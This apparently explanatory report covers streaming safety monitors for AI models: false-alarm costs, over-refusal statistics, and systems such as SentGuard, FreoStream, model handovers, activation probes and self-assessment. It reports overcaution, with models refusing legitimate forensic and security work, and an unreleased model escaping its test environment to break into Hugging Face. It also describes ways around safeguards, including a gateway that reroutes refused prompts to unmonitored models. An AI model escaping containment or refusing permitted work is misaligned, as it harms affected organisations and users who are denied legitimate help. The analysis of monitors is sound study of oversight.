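Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and restored it on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It gives no figure for the increase.

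Anthropic says it deliberately sets its classifiers to fire on some requests that are probably benign, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. It calls this a "safety margin" and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

On 6 August Anthropic began to roll out a retrained biology classifier. It had rewritten the classifier's training rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then generated new training data from them. In its own tests, Anthropic found about 85 per cent fewer fallbacks related to biology. If that cut applied evenly to the 500 health questions, the share sent to Opus would drop from 48.6 to about 7 per cent, though this is a guess until somebody repeats the test. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model, though a parent's question about a poisonous berry may now reach Fable.

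Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says Claude Code users will see about 60 per cent fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that reduction comes from a policy change that lets Fable look for vulnerabilities, though it still may not write exploits for them. Flagging a request to find a vulnerability was correct under the old policy but would now be a false alarm. The 60 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how much better the classifier has become at applying a fixed rule.

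Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the November release, says that many queries about biology and cybersecurity still go to less capable models and invites affected professionals to apply for verification. It doesn't give an updated figure for the share of sessions affected. None of the percentages for the Fable releases separates flags on requests from flags on partial answers.

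### Security teams and the "safety penalty"

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, gave the name "safety penalty" to what defenders lose when safeguards meant for the general public block legitimate security work. Its main example is a July incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model, running without its usual guardrails for a test, escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help with the forensic investigation, the model refused. Hugging Face lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

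Cisco Talos doesn't name the model that refused or say how long the delay was. *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, cites Hugging Face's account that Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work because their safeguards treated taking an exploit apart almost like using it. This is a technical version of confusing mention with use. Neither report makes clear whether the refusals came before the models had written anything or partway through an answer.

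One incident isn't enough to tell how common the problem is, and Cisco Talos recommends that security teams start by measuring their own refusal rates. This is useful because a team that knows its requests are legitimate has almost no harmful traffic, so its refusal rate is close to its false-alarm rate, at least under a policy that permits defensive work. A flag rate on public traffic, by contrast, mixes correct flags with false ones. To learn how many of its refusals came from judging early, the team would also have to record whether each one arrived before the answer or during it.

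In November, a product engineer described a smaller case in ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). He had asked Claude Code for easy security improvements to his own product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped it partway through the task. Verification would have taken several business days and required an identity document, so he moved the work to GLM 5.3, which confirmed the flaw and helped repair it. He doesn't say what triggered the monitor, which may have reacted to his request, the code the model had read, or the model's own description of the flaw.

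### When stopping is worth it

A service needs some way to decide how many false alarms to accept. Let $c_f$ be the cost of a false alarm, $c_m$ the cost of a miss, and $p$ the probability that a text is harmful. Stopping the text costs $(1-p)c_f$ on average, and letting it continue costs $p\,c_m$. Stopping is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}.$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should stop any text with more than a 1 per cent chance of being harmful. By design, about 99 in 100 of the texts it stops just above that threshold are harmless, even if every score is accurate. Anthropic applies this calculation in its safety margin.

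Passing a request to another model makes a false alarm less harmful, and so lowers the threshold. If Opus gives the user nine-tenths of the benefit Fable would have given, $c_f$ falls to a tenth of its former value and the threshold drops from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. A service with a good fallback can thus justify many more false alarms than one that shows an error message. How good the fallback is depends on the task. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports a test of AI agents in which Fable passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it completed itself, and the pass rate was 17.6 per cent where Opus took over. Those were different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of switching models.

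The harm from a miss is harder to estimate because it should include only harm that the stop would have prevented. In the dispute over Fable's export controls, Anthropic found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration that Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable. If that is right, letting Fable write it added very little danger, and blocking it was hardly worth any false alarms. But the discovery had cost Anthropic nearly three weeks of sales of its best model. Another miss of that kind would be extremely expensive for the company, whatever the harm to the public, and programmers now see more false alarms because of that difference. Anthropic has an interest in describing the technique as harmless, but outsiders can repeat its tests of other models.

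### A million answers

The threshold applies to one text at a time. To see what a monitor does to a whole service, assume that it judges a million answers, that 100 of them are harmful, and that it catches 95 per cent of those. The remaining 999,900 answers are harmless. The table compares two false-alarm rates:

| False-alarm rate | Harmless answers stopped | Harmful answers stopped | Wrongful stops for each correct one |
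|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | about 500 | 95 | 5 |
| 7.41% | about 74,000 | 95 | 780 |

The lower rate comes from Anthropic's shadow run, with every flag counted as a mistake, and the higher one is SentGuard's average streaming rate on five benchmarks. Those benchmarks contain a lot of alarming material, so SentGuard would almost certainly have a lower rate on ordinary traffic. The table shows how much the rate matters when harm is rare, and shouldn't be read as a ranking of the two systems.

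Now suppose again that a miss does as much harm as 99 false alarms. The 95 correct stops then prevent as much harm as 9,405 false alarms would cause. At the lower rate, the monitor prevents far more harm than it does, since it causes only 500 false alarms. At the higher rate, it does about eight times as much harm as it prevents. Under these assumptions, the break-even point is a false-alarm rate of about 0.94 per cent. If 1,000 of the million answers were harmful, the break-even rate would be about ten times as high.

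Waiting for more text could prevent only some of the 74,000 wrongful stops. If the same monitor would flag 2 per cent of harmless answers after reading them whole, about 54,000 of the stops come from judging early, and the other 20,000 would happen anyway.

### Costs that the counts leave out

The calculation gives every false alarm the same weight, but a refusal before the first word wastes a few seconds, while a stop late in a long task can waste hours of work. Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial output after a refusal, unless a second model takes over, and charges for the tokens already produced. It also charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, including those in biology, to disrupt attacks on its safeguards. The categories where it does this had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but a biologist still pays when the monitor flags a harmless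 request.

Users then try again by rewording the request, removing whatever they think caused the flag, or opening a new chat. On Anthropic's chat service, after a switch to Opus, the conversation stays there until the user changes it back, and Anthropic warns that Fable may switch again if the original message is still in the conversation. For developers who use automatic fallback, later requests in the same conversation go straight to the second model for about an hour. One false alarm can therefore affect a dozen answers, and a count of flags misses the later ones because they trigger no new flag.

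A monitor's flag rate may fall because the monitor has improved or because the people it used to interrupt have stopped sending requests. For example, Anthropic's help page advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research. Biologists who follow that advice lower the flag rate because they no longer send requests that could set off false alarms.

Others take their work to a model with no monitor, as Hugging Face and the product engineer did. Cisco Talos suggests automating this with a gateway that detects refusals and passes the prompt to an unrestricted model under the team's own control. That makes sense for the team, but it weakens the case for a strict monitor. If a few of the users who leave have bad intentions, their requests no longer pass through any safeguard, and the operator loses the chance to notice a pattern of misuse.

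Of the harms false alarms cause, lost trust is the hardest to measure. Fable launched with a further safeguard, against work on competing AI models, that secretly made the model's answers worse. Claburn reports Anthropic's estimate that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1 per cent of the traffic, about 30 per cent of their requests would be affected. Because the safeguard worked in secret, users outside those organisations could also wonder whether a poor answer about machine learning was deliberate.

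Anthropic apologised within days and made the safeguard visible. In its statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. By that reasoning, telling users about each flag may lead to more false alarms, but users can at least see those errors, report them and ask another model.

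## Tests of waiting and checking again before stopping a text

When a monitor flags a sentence, the service can hold the text back, run a second check, or pass the work to another model instead of ending the answer at once. Averaging scores over 16 tokens and requiring two flags in a row also delay a stop, but only by a few words. That is too short for the train letter, which needs two more sentences before it is clearly fiction.

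### Checking one sentence while the model writes the next

SentGuard, the monitor that Yu and colleagues built, holds each sentence in a hidden buffer and checks it while the model writes the next. Users see a sentence only after it passes, so they stay about one sentence behind the model.

The delay depends on whether a check takes longer than writing a sentence. Let an answer have $N$ tokens in $M$ chunks, let the model write $v$ tokens a second, and let each check take $D$ seconds. The model needs $N/(Mv)$ seconds to write a chunk, so each check except the last holds the user up by

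$$\Delta=\max\left(0,\ D-\frac{N}{Mv}\right).$$

The last check has no writing to overlap with, so the monitor adds $(M-1)\Delta+D$ in total. If the model pauses for every check instead, the added delay is $MD$. Yu and colleagues measured an average of 36 milliseconds per check and applied it to their average test answer, which has 160 tokens in 16 chunks:

| Tokens written per second | Time to write a chunk | Added delay if writing continues | Added delay if writing pauses |
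|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 ms | 36 ms | 576 ms |
| 160 | 62.5 ms | 36 ms | 576 ms |
| 320 | 31.25 ms | 107.25 ms | 576 ms |

A single check on the finished answer would also add 36 milliseconds, so the other 15 checks add no further delay at most speeds. They add delay only above about 278 tokens a second, when the model writes a chunk faster than SentGuard can check one. At 320 tokens a second, Yu and colleagues report a delay of 102.5 milliseconds, slightly less than their formula gives.

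These delays come from replayed answers and average values, not from a live service. Real chunks vary in length, and SentGuard's program also cuts at commas. At 160 tokens a second, a two-token chunk such as "However," takes only 12.5 milliseconds to write, so the user would have to wait for the check. The figures also leave out the wait for the first chunk. At 20 tokens a second, nothing appears for 536 milliseconds, while ordinary streaming would show the first token after 50 milliseconds.

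The buffer doesn't remove any false alarms because it gives SentGuard no extra text to judge by. SentGuard's fairly low streaming false-alarm rate must therefore come from its training.

SentGuard could support a longer wait because it has a third verdict, "uncertain", for text with warning signs but too little evidence. A service could keep holding the text after "uncertain" and stop it only after "unsafe". Yu and colleagues describe this looser setting but ran their streaming tests with the stricter one, so the tests don't show how many false alarms a longer wait would have prevented.

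### When the explanation comes a page later

A model writing 80 tokens a second would take about half a second to get from the end of the train letter to the inspector's kettle. If the novelist leaves the letter unexplained for a page of 500 tokens, the user waits about 6 seconds at that speed, or 25 seconds at 20 tokens a second.

The position of the doubtful passage matters as much as the length of the hold. People read perhaps four words a second, far more slowly than most models write, so a user who has already received a page may not notice a six-second hold. If the answer opens with the doubtful passage, the user has nothing to read during the hold. Violent fiction often opens this way, as do histories that begin with a perpetrator's order, so the delay is most noticeable in the texts that most need the hold.

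A service that holds a text and lets the model finish before deciding also uses computation that an early stop would save. On StreamSafe, SentGuard stopped harmful answers after 9 per cent of their tokens on average and saved 164 tokens per answer.

The monitor must also be able to reverse its judgment. When Yu and colleagues checked their training labels, they required that if a partial answer was labelled unsafe, every longer version of it was too, unless they corrected the earlier label. That rule suits a monitor that stops at the first flag, but a monitor that holds text needs examples that change from unsafe to safe, such as an apparent threat that turns out to be a letter in a novel. The guarantee for edit automata also depends on recognising when a text has become acceptable.

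### A second opinion from FreoStream

FreoStream, published in June 2026, is designed to recheck "unsafe" verdicts without waiting for the rest of the text. Its first monitor, the smallest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream (0.6 billion parameters), judges every token. An "unsafe" verdict starts a second model, which consists of the same monitor plus an adapter (a small set of extra weights).

The second model reads the request and the partial answer, then writes a short summary of what will probably come next. It uses that prediction to reason about whether the text is safe, then gives its own verdict. The service stops the answer only if both models judge the text unsafe. In the train letter example, the second model might predict that a detective will examine the envelope, and therefore judge the text safe despite the first model's flag.

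To train the second model, the researchers collected 6,240 answers that a larger Qwen3Guard-Stream had flagged partway through. Of these, 2,948 were harmless, so the second model learned from another monitor's false alarms. GPT-4o wrote the predictions and the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each prediction with the rest of the answer, and the researchers dropped the poor matches.

They also retrained the first monitor to catch harmful requests in disguise. Let $g_s$ be the change to its weights that ordinary safety training calls for, and $g_r$ the change that the reasoning examples call for. With the published settings, the update is essentially

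$$g_s+\frac{\langle g_r,g_s\rangle}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}\,g_s.$$

Both terms are multiples of $g_s$, so the reasoning examples mainly change the size of each training step. Any improvement from this part may come more from the additional safety training than from reasoning.

*FreoStream* reports tests on answers from GPT-4o and from DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering. The over-refusal rate is the average share of harmless answers withheld across four benchmarks, including FalseReject and the hard part of OR-Bench. Attack success is the average share of harmful answers that got through across four ways of disguising a request. All figures are percentages:

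| Monitor | GPT-4o: over-refusal | GPT-4o: attack success | DeepSeek-R1: over-refusal | DeepSeek-R1: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 0.6 billion | 28.37 | 17.18 | 19.38 | 8.60 |
| Retrained, no second check | 28.71 | 12.03 | 20.87 | 6.46 |
| Original, with second check | 7.11 | 17.10 | 9.30 | 8.73 |
| FreoStream (retrained, with second check) | 7.20 | 12.51 | 9.37 | 6.35 |
| Original, 8 billion | 11.41 | 23.95 | 11.27 | 15.93 |
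| Full-text Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 17.09 | 30.27 | 15.68 | 16.32 |

The second check accounts for essentially all of the drop in over-refusal, and the retraining accounts for the drop in attack success. With GPT-4o as the writer, adding the second check to the retrained monitor cut the number of harmless answers withheld from 1,064 to 262 out of 3,597. Successful attacks rose from 120 to 123 out of 1,348. These counts are calculated from the published rates and sample sizes. Even if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the 802 fewer false alarms outweigh the three additional misses.

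With DeepSeek-R1, average attack success fell from 6.46 to 6.35 per cent when the researchers added the second check. That check can only cancel stops, so it can't block additional attacks, and differences of this size are probably noise in the scoring.

### Where the improvement comes from

The full-text version of Qwen3Guard, which read complete answers, withheld 17.09 per cent of GPT-4o's harmless ones. Early judgement can therefore explain only part of the 28.37 per cent that the streaming monitor withheld. The gap of 11.28 points is a rough guide to the excess rate, because the two monitors were trained separately. For DeepSeek-R1's answers, the gap is only 3.70 points.

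FreoStream withheld fewer harmless answers than the full-text monitor, although it had read less of each one. Its second model must therefore correct some errors that reading more text wouldn't. But three other monitors that reason about safety withheld between 10.57 and 26.38 per cent of GPT-4o's harmless answers after reading them in full, so reasoning alone doesn't guarantee such corrections.

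It is unclear whether predicting the rest of the text helps FreoStream. Removing its second check removed the prediction, the reasoning and the training on false alarms all at once, so the test did not isolate the effect of prediction. A fairer test would compare FreoStream with a version whose second check reasons without predicting, and with one whose second check reads the real continuation.

A prediction adds no information to the request and the partial answer, so if a real threat and a scene from a crime story share both, the second model has to give them the same chance of being harmless. In such cases, StreamGuard learns from 16 sampled continuations, while FreoStream relies on one summary of the most likely outcome. FreoStream's training also leaves out many surprising endings, such as a detective appearing without warning, because the researchers dropped examples whose continuation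 GPT-4o had failed to predict.

The training and test data overlap. Most of the harmless training answers respond to requests from OR-Bench, and two of the four attack methods also appear in training. But if OR-Bench is left out, average over-refusal still falls from 21.21 to 5.74 per cent with GPT-4o and from 10.56 to 4.34 per cent with DeepSeek-R1. The three additional successful attacks on GPT-4o all used WordGame, which hides a harmful request in a word puzzle and was not in the training data. The second check may therefore let through more attacks when the attack method is new.

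GPT-5 classified each answer as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. The resulting rate only approximates a streaming false-alarm rate, because GPT-5 could count an answer that broke off near its end as a direct answer, or count as a false alarm a case where GPT-4o itself had avoided the question. The researchers removed plain refusals beforehand, but evasive answers may have remained.

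The results for larger monitors are harder to interpret because the tables disagree. The main tables give the 8-billion-parameter monitor an average over-refusal rate of 11.41 or 11.27 per cent, depending on the writing model, but a later table gives 16.73 per cent. FreoStream lowers the rate to 6.92 per cent in the later table, an improvement of about 4 or 10 points depending on which baseline is right. The monitor's attack success rate also differs, at 23.95 and 15.93 per cent in the main tables and 17.88 per cent in the later one. FreoStream does better on both measures whichever baseline is right.

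### What the model writes during the second check

The writing model doesn't pause while FreoStream's second model runs. This keeps the total time close to that of the original monitor, but the timing tests don't show how much text a user could read before a stop. The second model may write up to 1,024 tokens. If it takes three seconds and the writing model produces 80 tokens a second, the text will be 240 tokens longer when the verdict arrives.

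Some harmful text will reach the user if the service shows those tokens at once, but the user has to wait if it holds them, as SentGuard's buffer would. The buffer would also contain the real continuation that the second model is trying to predict, so the service could let that model read those 240 tokens. In the crime scene, they would include the inspector, the typewriter and the kettle. Neither FreoStream nor SentGuard does this, though a combination of the two could.

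Long texts give the second model more chances to make a mistake. If it upholds 5 per cent of false flags, and a chapter triggers ten independent false flags, it will stop that chapter about 40 per cent of the time. *FreoStream* lists longer texts among the settings that still need testing.

### Holding and rewriting in practice

OpenAI pauses some answers about cybersecurity and biology from its GPT-5.6 models. The user sees a notice that the request needs additional safety checks while an automated check runs. The answer then continues, or the user sees "This content can't be shown". While waiting, the user may be able to retry the request with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but weaker model that doesn't use these checks.

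If many recent requests from an account look risky, the checks may run on every request from that account to the two stronger models, so the hold can also delay unrelated requests. For example, a security teacher could wait longer for help with a timetable.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on Sol, the strongest of these models, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. It notes that the safeguards can inconvenience harmless users but doesn't say how often. It also doesn't give the share of held answers that the second check releases, so outsiders can't tell how many false alarms that check prevents. Anthropic's shadow run is more informative about escalation, as it showed that the second classifier cleared more than 99 per cent of what the first had flagged.

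A service could also replace a suspicious passage and carry on. Yu and colleagues suggest letting the model continue with general safety information only, but don't test this. The nearest experiment, in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026), concerns video. After an alarm, the system withholds a piece of video, returns to the state before it and generates a safer version. This didn't work when the system relied only on a monitor of the generator's internal state. When a separate check examined the pictures in every new version before release, the system interrupted no harmless streams, but 25.09 frames of harmful video still got through.

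If a false alarm leads the service to rewrite a novelist's page, the novelist keeps the page but may lose the threatening letter in it, and might not know that the service changed anything.

### Handing the text to another model

A handover makes sense when the danger depends on how capable the model is. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8, and those about biology go to Opus 5. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no answer from either. Opus 5.5 likewise passes risky biology requests to Opus 5, which is less capable and doesn't pass them on, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A handover does little for the train letter, because a weaker model can write a threat just as well.

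Vals AI has measured what handovers save. It ran Fable 5.1 with two Opus models as substitutes, then scored the same results again with every handover counted as a failure. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives these figures:

| Test | Tasks | Handed over | Score with handover | Score if handovers count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 267 | 23 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| SRE Bench | 262 | 195 | 22.90% | 10.69% |

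The scores imply that 16 of the 23 tasks handed over on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, were solved, but only 32 of the 195 (16 per cent) on SRE Bench. Fable solved 42 per cent of the SRE tasks it kept, but those may have been easier, so the difference between the two SRE rates doesn't measure how much the switch lowered the success rate.

Even with frequent handovers to a weaker model, users can do better than if they had chosen that model from the start. Mercor, a company that publishes software engineering tests, ran Fable 5 again after Anthropic added the broader cybersecurity classifier in July. The classifier lowered Fable's score by about 10 points to 54.8 per cent. This removed about half of Fable's lead over Opus 4.8, which scored 45.3 per cent alone.

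Handing a task over to a second model should help most when the flag comes late. LatchBio ran Fable 5.1 on biology tasks 10,552 times. Outside its tests of dangerous biology, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. Typically, the model had already written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. LatchBio recommends setting up a second model so that this work isn't lost.

When a second model takes over a streamed answer, Anthropic gives it the visible text but not the first model's reasoning or other output, so some of the first model's work may be lost. A novelist loses little because the visible text contains the story so far, but for a biologist, the second model may have to repeat part of the analysis.

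Users of Claude's apps can turn automatic switching off. A flag then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or choose another model. This avoids switching models in the middle of a story, but the user has to work out which words caused the flag.

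## How a model could show early that its text is harmless

Holding text back, checking it again and handing it over all happen after a monitor flags it. The writing model could provide evidence that its text is harmless before the alarming part arrives. It could put the reassuring words first or write a plan that only the monitor reads. The service could also examine the model's activations for signs of what comes next, or have the model judge its own answer.

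### Putting the treatment before the poison

Suppose a parent asks what to know about the invented marsh lantern berries. The model can give the same five sentences in two orders, and a monitor that checks each sentence will learn different things along the way:

| Check | Danger first | Treatment first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The berries slow the heart." This could be botany, medicine or a plan to harm somebody. | "If your child has eaten marsh lantern berries, ring a poison centre at once." This is advice to a parent about an accident. |
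| 2 | "A handful can kill a small child." The text now has a possible victim and a deadly amount. | "Take a sprig to the hospital, where doctors can give the antidote." The aim is to save the child. |
| 3 | "They taste sweet, so children seldom spit them out." A warning would include this, and so would advice to a poisoner. | "The berries slow the heart." This explains the hurry. |
| 4 | "If your child has eaten any, ring a poison centre at once." The purpose becomes clear. | "A handful can kill a small child." The amount helps the parent judge the danger. |
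| 5 | "Take a sprig to the hospital, where doctors can give the antidote." This confirms the purpose. | "They taste sweet, so children seldom spit them out." The child may have eaten several. |

If the answer gives the treatment first, every prefix reads as help for a parent. A service could then enforce a strict rule that text must never look harmful, even partway through, and still deliver the whole answer.

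The finished answers contain the same facts, so reordering can reduce only the excess rate. Even if a monitor stops the reordered answer, the parent has at least read the advice to ring a poison centre.

A framing sentence at the top of the text also has to stay within the part the monitor reads. If the monitor reads a sliding window, as NVIDIA's does, the service would have to attach the sentence about the child to every later chunk, or the model would have to repeat it.

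These benefits are predictions, and related tests give reason for caution. Early words of condemnation didn't stop most of the HateCheck detectors from flagging quoted hatred, and claims of permission didn't help the student security teams. The claims of permission came from users, though, and a monitor might give more weight to a statement of purpose in the model's own text.

### A plan that the user cannot write

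A novelist would hardly want the page about the Thursday train to open with a notice that an inspector is on her way. The model could put that notice in a separate channel, which the monitor reads and the user never sees:

> This scene from a detective story opens with a threatening letter, which an inspector reads in the third sentence. It contains no real names or addresses.

The monitor would compare this plan with the policy, then compare each sentence with the plan. The plan already includes the threat in the second sentence. If a signature follows instead of an inspector, the text has departed from its plan and the service can stop it. The service can also use the plan to estimate how long to hold a doubtful passage, which here is one sentence. Without a hold, the user would read the threat before anyone could tell that the plan was false.

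Users must not be able to write in the channel, or anyone could supply a reassuring plan. The service would have to remove the channel's markers from whatever users send and prevent them from writing the opening of the model's answer. Users would still influence the plan through their requests.

*A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Mitigation with Red Flag Tokens* (2025) tests part of this idea. It trains a model to produce a special token when its text becomes harmful. The service checks for the token and filters it out before the user receives anything, and a plan could be handled in much the same way. But the token signals harm, and its absence is weaker evidence that the text is harmless than a plan that says what the text is for. The method also offers no protection when users have the model's weights and run it themselves.

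*SFCoT* (2026) checks the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It scores each step for wording, meaning and compliance with policy, then uses a weighted average of the scores to classify the step as safe, unsafe or in between. It rewords suspicious steps in several ways that keep their meaning and measures how much the scores vary. Checking the reasoning resembles vetting a plan, except that a reasoning step doesn't commit the model to anything.

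A model that states a plan may not follow it. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) gives an example in which a model's reasoning acknowledges that a task is illegal, but its answer provides the harmful instructions anyway. Such reasoning misled both human readers and text classifiers that tried to predict whether the answer would be safe. A plan could mislead a monitor in the same way, so a service should never clear a text based on its plan alone.

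### What activations reveal about later text

A model computes its activations from the request and the text so far, so they can't contain any fact missing from both, but they may reflect how this particular model tends to continue. An outside monitor has to guess how often a threatening letter from the model would turn out to be part of a detective story. A probe on the activations might give a better estimate, though it couldn't predict the random choice of each token.

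*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reported an early sign that activations carry such information. Pal and colleagues took the activations at a single token in GPT-J-6B, a model from 2021, and transplanted them into unrelated text to see what the model would write. At some layers, this predicted tokens beyond the next one with more than 48 per cent accuracy, compared with about 20 per cent for a baseline that used only which tokens tend to follow each other. They looked no more than three tokens past the next one, and used only places where the model had predicted the next token correctly.

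Some features of an answer can be predicted much further ahead. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on activations from the end of the request, before the model had written a word. The probes predicted the length of the answer well, and beat chance at predicting which of four animals a story would feature. This is close to predicting that an inspector will appear later in the crime scene. But the prompts had asked for a story about an animal, and predicting which animal is easier than predicting whether a letter will turn out to be fiction. Accuracy also fell in the middle of answers and recovered towards the end. A monitor would need the forecast just after the alarming sentence, wherever that is.

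Paragraph breaks seem to be good places to look for signs of what a model will write next. In *ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025), a decoder read a small Llama model's activations at a break and predicted the next paragraph about as well as if it had seen that paragraph's first five tokens. A second experiment used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 20 pairs of topics. Text decoded from the activations had an average similarity to the second topic of 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it.

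If the letter about the train had its own paragraph, a probe reading activations during the threat might therefore detect little about what comes next, but it might detect much more at the blank line after the threat. After a flag, the service could let the model write the break, which takes about one token, and read the activations there before deciding. Those activations are unlikely to reveal the whole story. When Pochinkov and colleagues tried to decode an outline of an entire answer, 54 per cent of the outlines matched its subject at least moderately, but only 24 per cent matched even minimal details.

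In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found a similar contrast between ordinary text and text with a strong pattern. In ordinary text, their probes predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than guessing from overall token frequencies. In rhyming couplets, the coming rhyme was detectable at the line break, especially in larger models. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, up to 63 per cent of second lines changed to the new rhyme, but the swap had almost no effect in the other models they tested.

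So a model can carry information about later text that it isn't using at that point. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) defines planning more narrowly: the activations must encode a future token and also influence what the model writes. A monitor could rely on the first condition alone, since a reliable forecast is useful whatever produces it. Still, retraining could remove an unused signal without changing the model's writing, and a probe that relied on it would then fail without warning.

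Two studies are more closely related to safety, although they predict refusal. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four open-weight models that reason before they answer. A probe on the first token of the reasoning predicted whether the model would refuse. Given one case that ended in refusal and one that did not, the probe ranked them correctly 84 to 95 per cent of the time, while predictions from the token's text were little better than chance. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed.

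Such a probe might prevent some of the false alarms on StreamSafe, where a model may restate a dangerous request before declining it. It can't help the novelist, because writing a detective scene and writing a real threat both count as compliance.

Chan and colleagues used a linear probe on the activations from a model's reasoning to predict whether its answers to harmful requests would be safe. On one benchmark, the probe identified safe answers with an F1 of 69.1, compared with 52.1 for GPT-4.1-nano, which read the reasoning's text. The probe could make its prediction from the first 20 sentences of reasoning, up to 50 sentences before the answer. The test included no harmless requests, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate for them.

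A probe for the novelist would need different training data. Each example would be a finished answer by the same model that contains an alarming passage and complies with the request, labeled by whether the answer turned out harmful. The results on story characters and paragraph breaks make this worth trying, but don't show that it would work.

### Judging the answer once it is finished

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude's assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation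 and needs to generate only a few more tokens.

At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, which can also make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also report that the method found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and that it improves as models become more capable.

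Self-assessment begins after the last token, too late to be an early signal. By then, a user who receives a streamed answer may have read all of it. Self-assessment also can't prevent the false alarm on the crime scene, because a monitor that stops the text at the second sentence leaves no finished scene to assess. Its false positives come from reading the whole conversation, so none of them count toward the excess rate.

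A false-positive rate of 1 per cent would also be high for an automatic stop. In a million answers, 100 of them harmful, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms. If the method caught 78 of the harmful answers and a miss did as much harm as 99 false alarms, those catches would make up for only 7,722 of the false alarms. The rate is easier to accept when a flag only adds a conversation to a review queue. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), Anthropic uses the method this way because it did poorly at blocking attacks live.

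O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the same model writes the answer and judges it. If a user has manipulated the model into writing something harmful, the manipulation may also affect its assessment. A separate monitor is less likely to share that error, though it may understand the conversation less well.

A service could try to get a self-assessment earlier by pausing the model after a flag and asking it where the text is going. This would take little compute, for the same reason the full assessment does. Dong and colleagues give some reason to doubt it would work, because the models they asked to estimate the length of their own answers did much worse than the probes. It might be safer to use finished assessments to label training data for an early monitor. If a monitor in a shadow run flags the letter and the later assessment judges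 the scene harmless, developers have found a likely false alarm to train on.

### When a signal deserves belief

The value of any of these signals depends on how often harmful texts carry it too. Let $H$ mean that a text is harmful, $B$ that it is harmless and $s$ that it carries the signal. Bayes' rule in odds form is

$$\frac{P(H\mid s)}{P(B\mid s)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(s\mid H)}{P(s\mid B)}.$$

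The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If 10 per cent of harmful texts and 90 per cent of harmless ones carry the signal, the ratio is 1/9, so the signal divides the odds of harm by nine. Suppose that for every ten detective scenes that open like the train letter, one real threat does too. The signal then lowers the odds of harm from 1:10 to 1:90, and the probability from 9.1 to 1.1 per cent. A service that stops everything above 1 per cent would still stop the text. If harmful texts carry the signal as often as harmless ones, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

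The rule also applies to texts without the signal. Ninety per cent of harmful texts and 10 per cent of harmless ones lack it, so its absence raises the odds of harm ninefold, from 1:10 to 9:10, or a probability of 47 per cent. A novelist who writes no preface could therefore face more false alarms than before the monitor used prefaces as a signal.

The likelihood ratio can change once people know which signal the monitor treats as evidence that a text is harmless. If the share of harmful texts with the signal rises from 10 to 50 per cent, seeing the signal lowers the odds of harm by a factor of only 1.8.

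Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk can be informative when both sides want the same outcome. A parent who mentions a child's accident wants the monitor to judge the situation correctly. But a poisoner can write the same words just as easily, so the monitor can't tell the two apart from the words alone.

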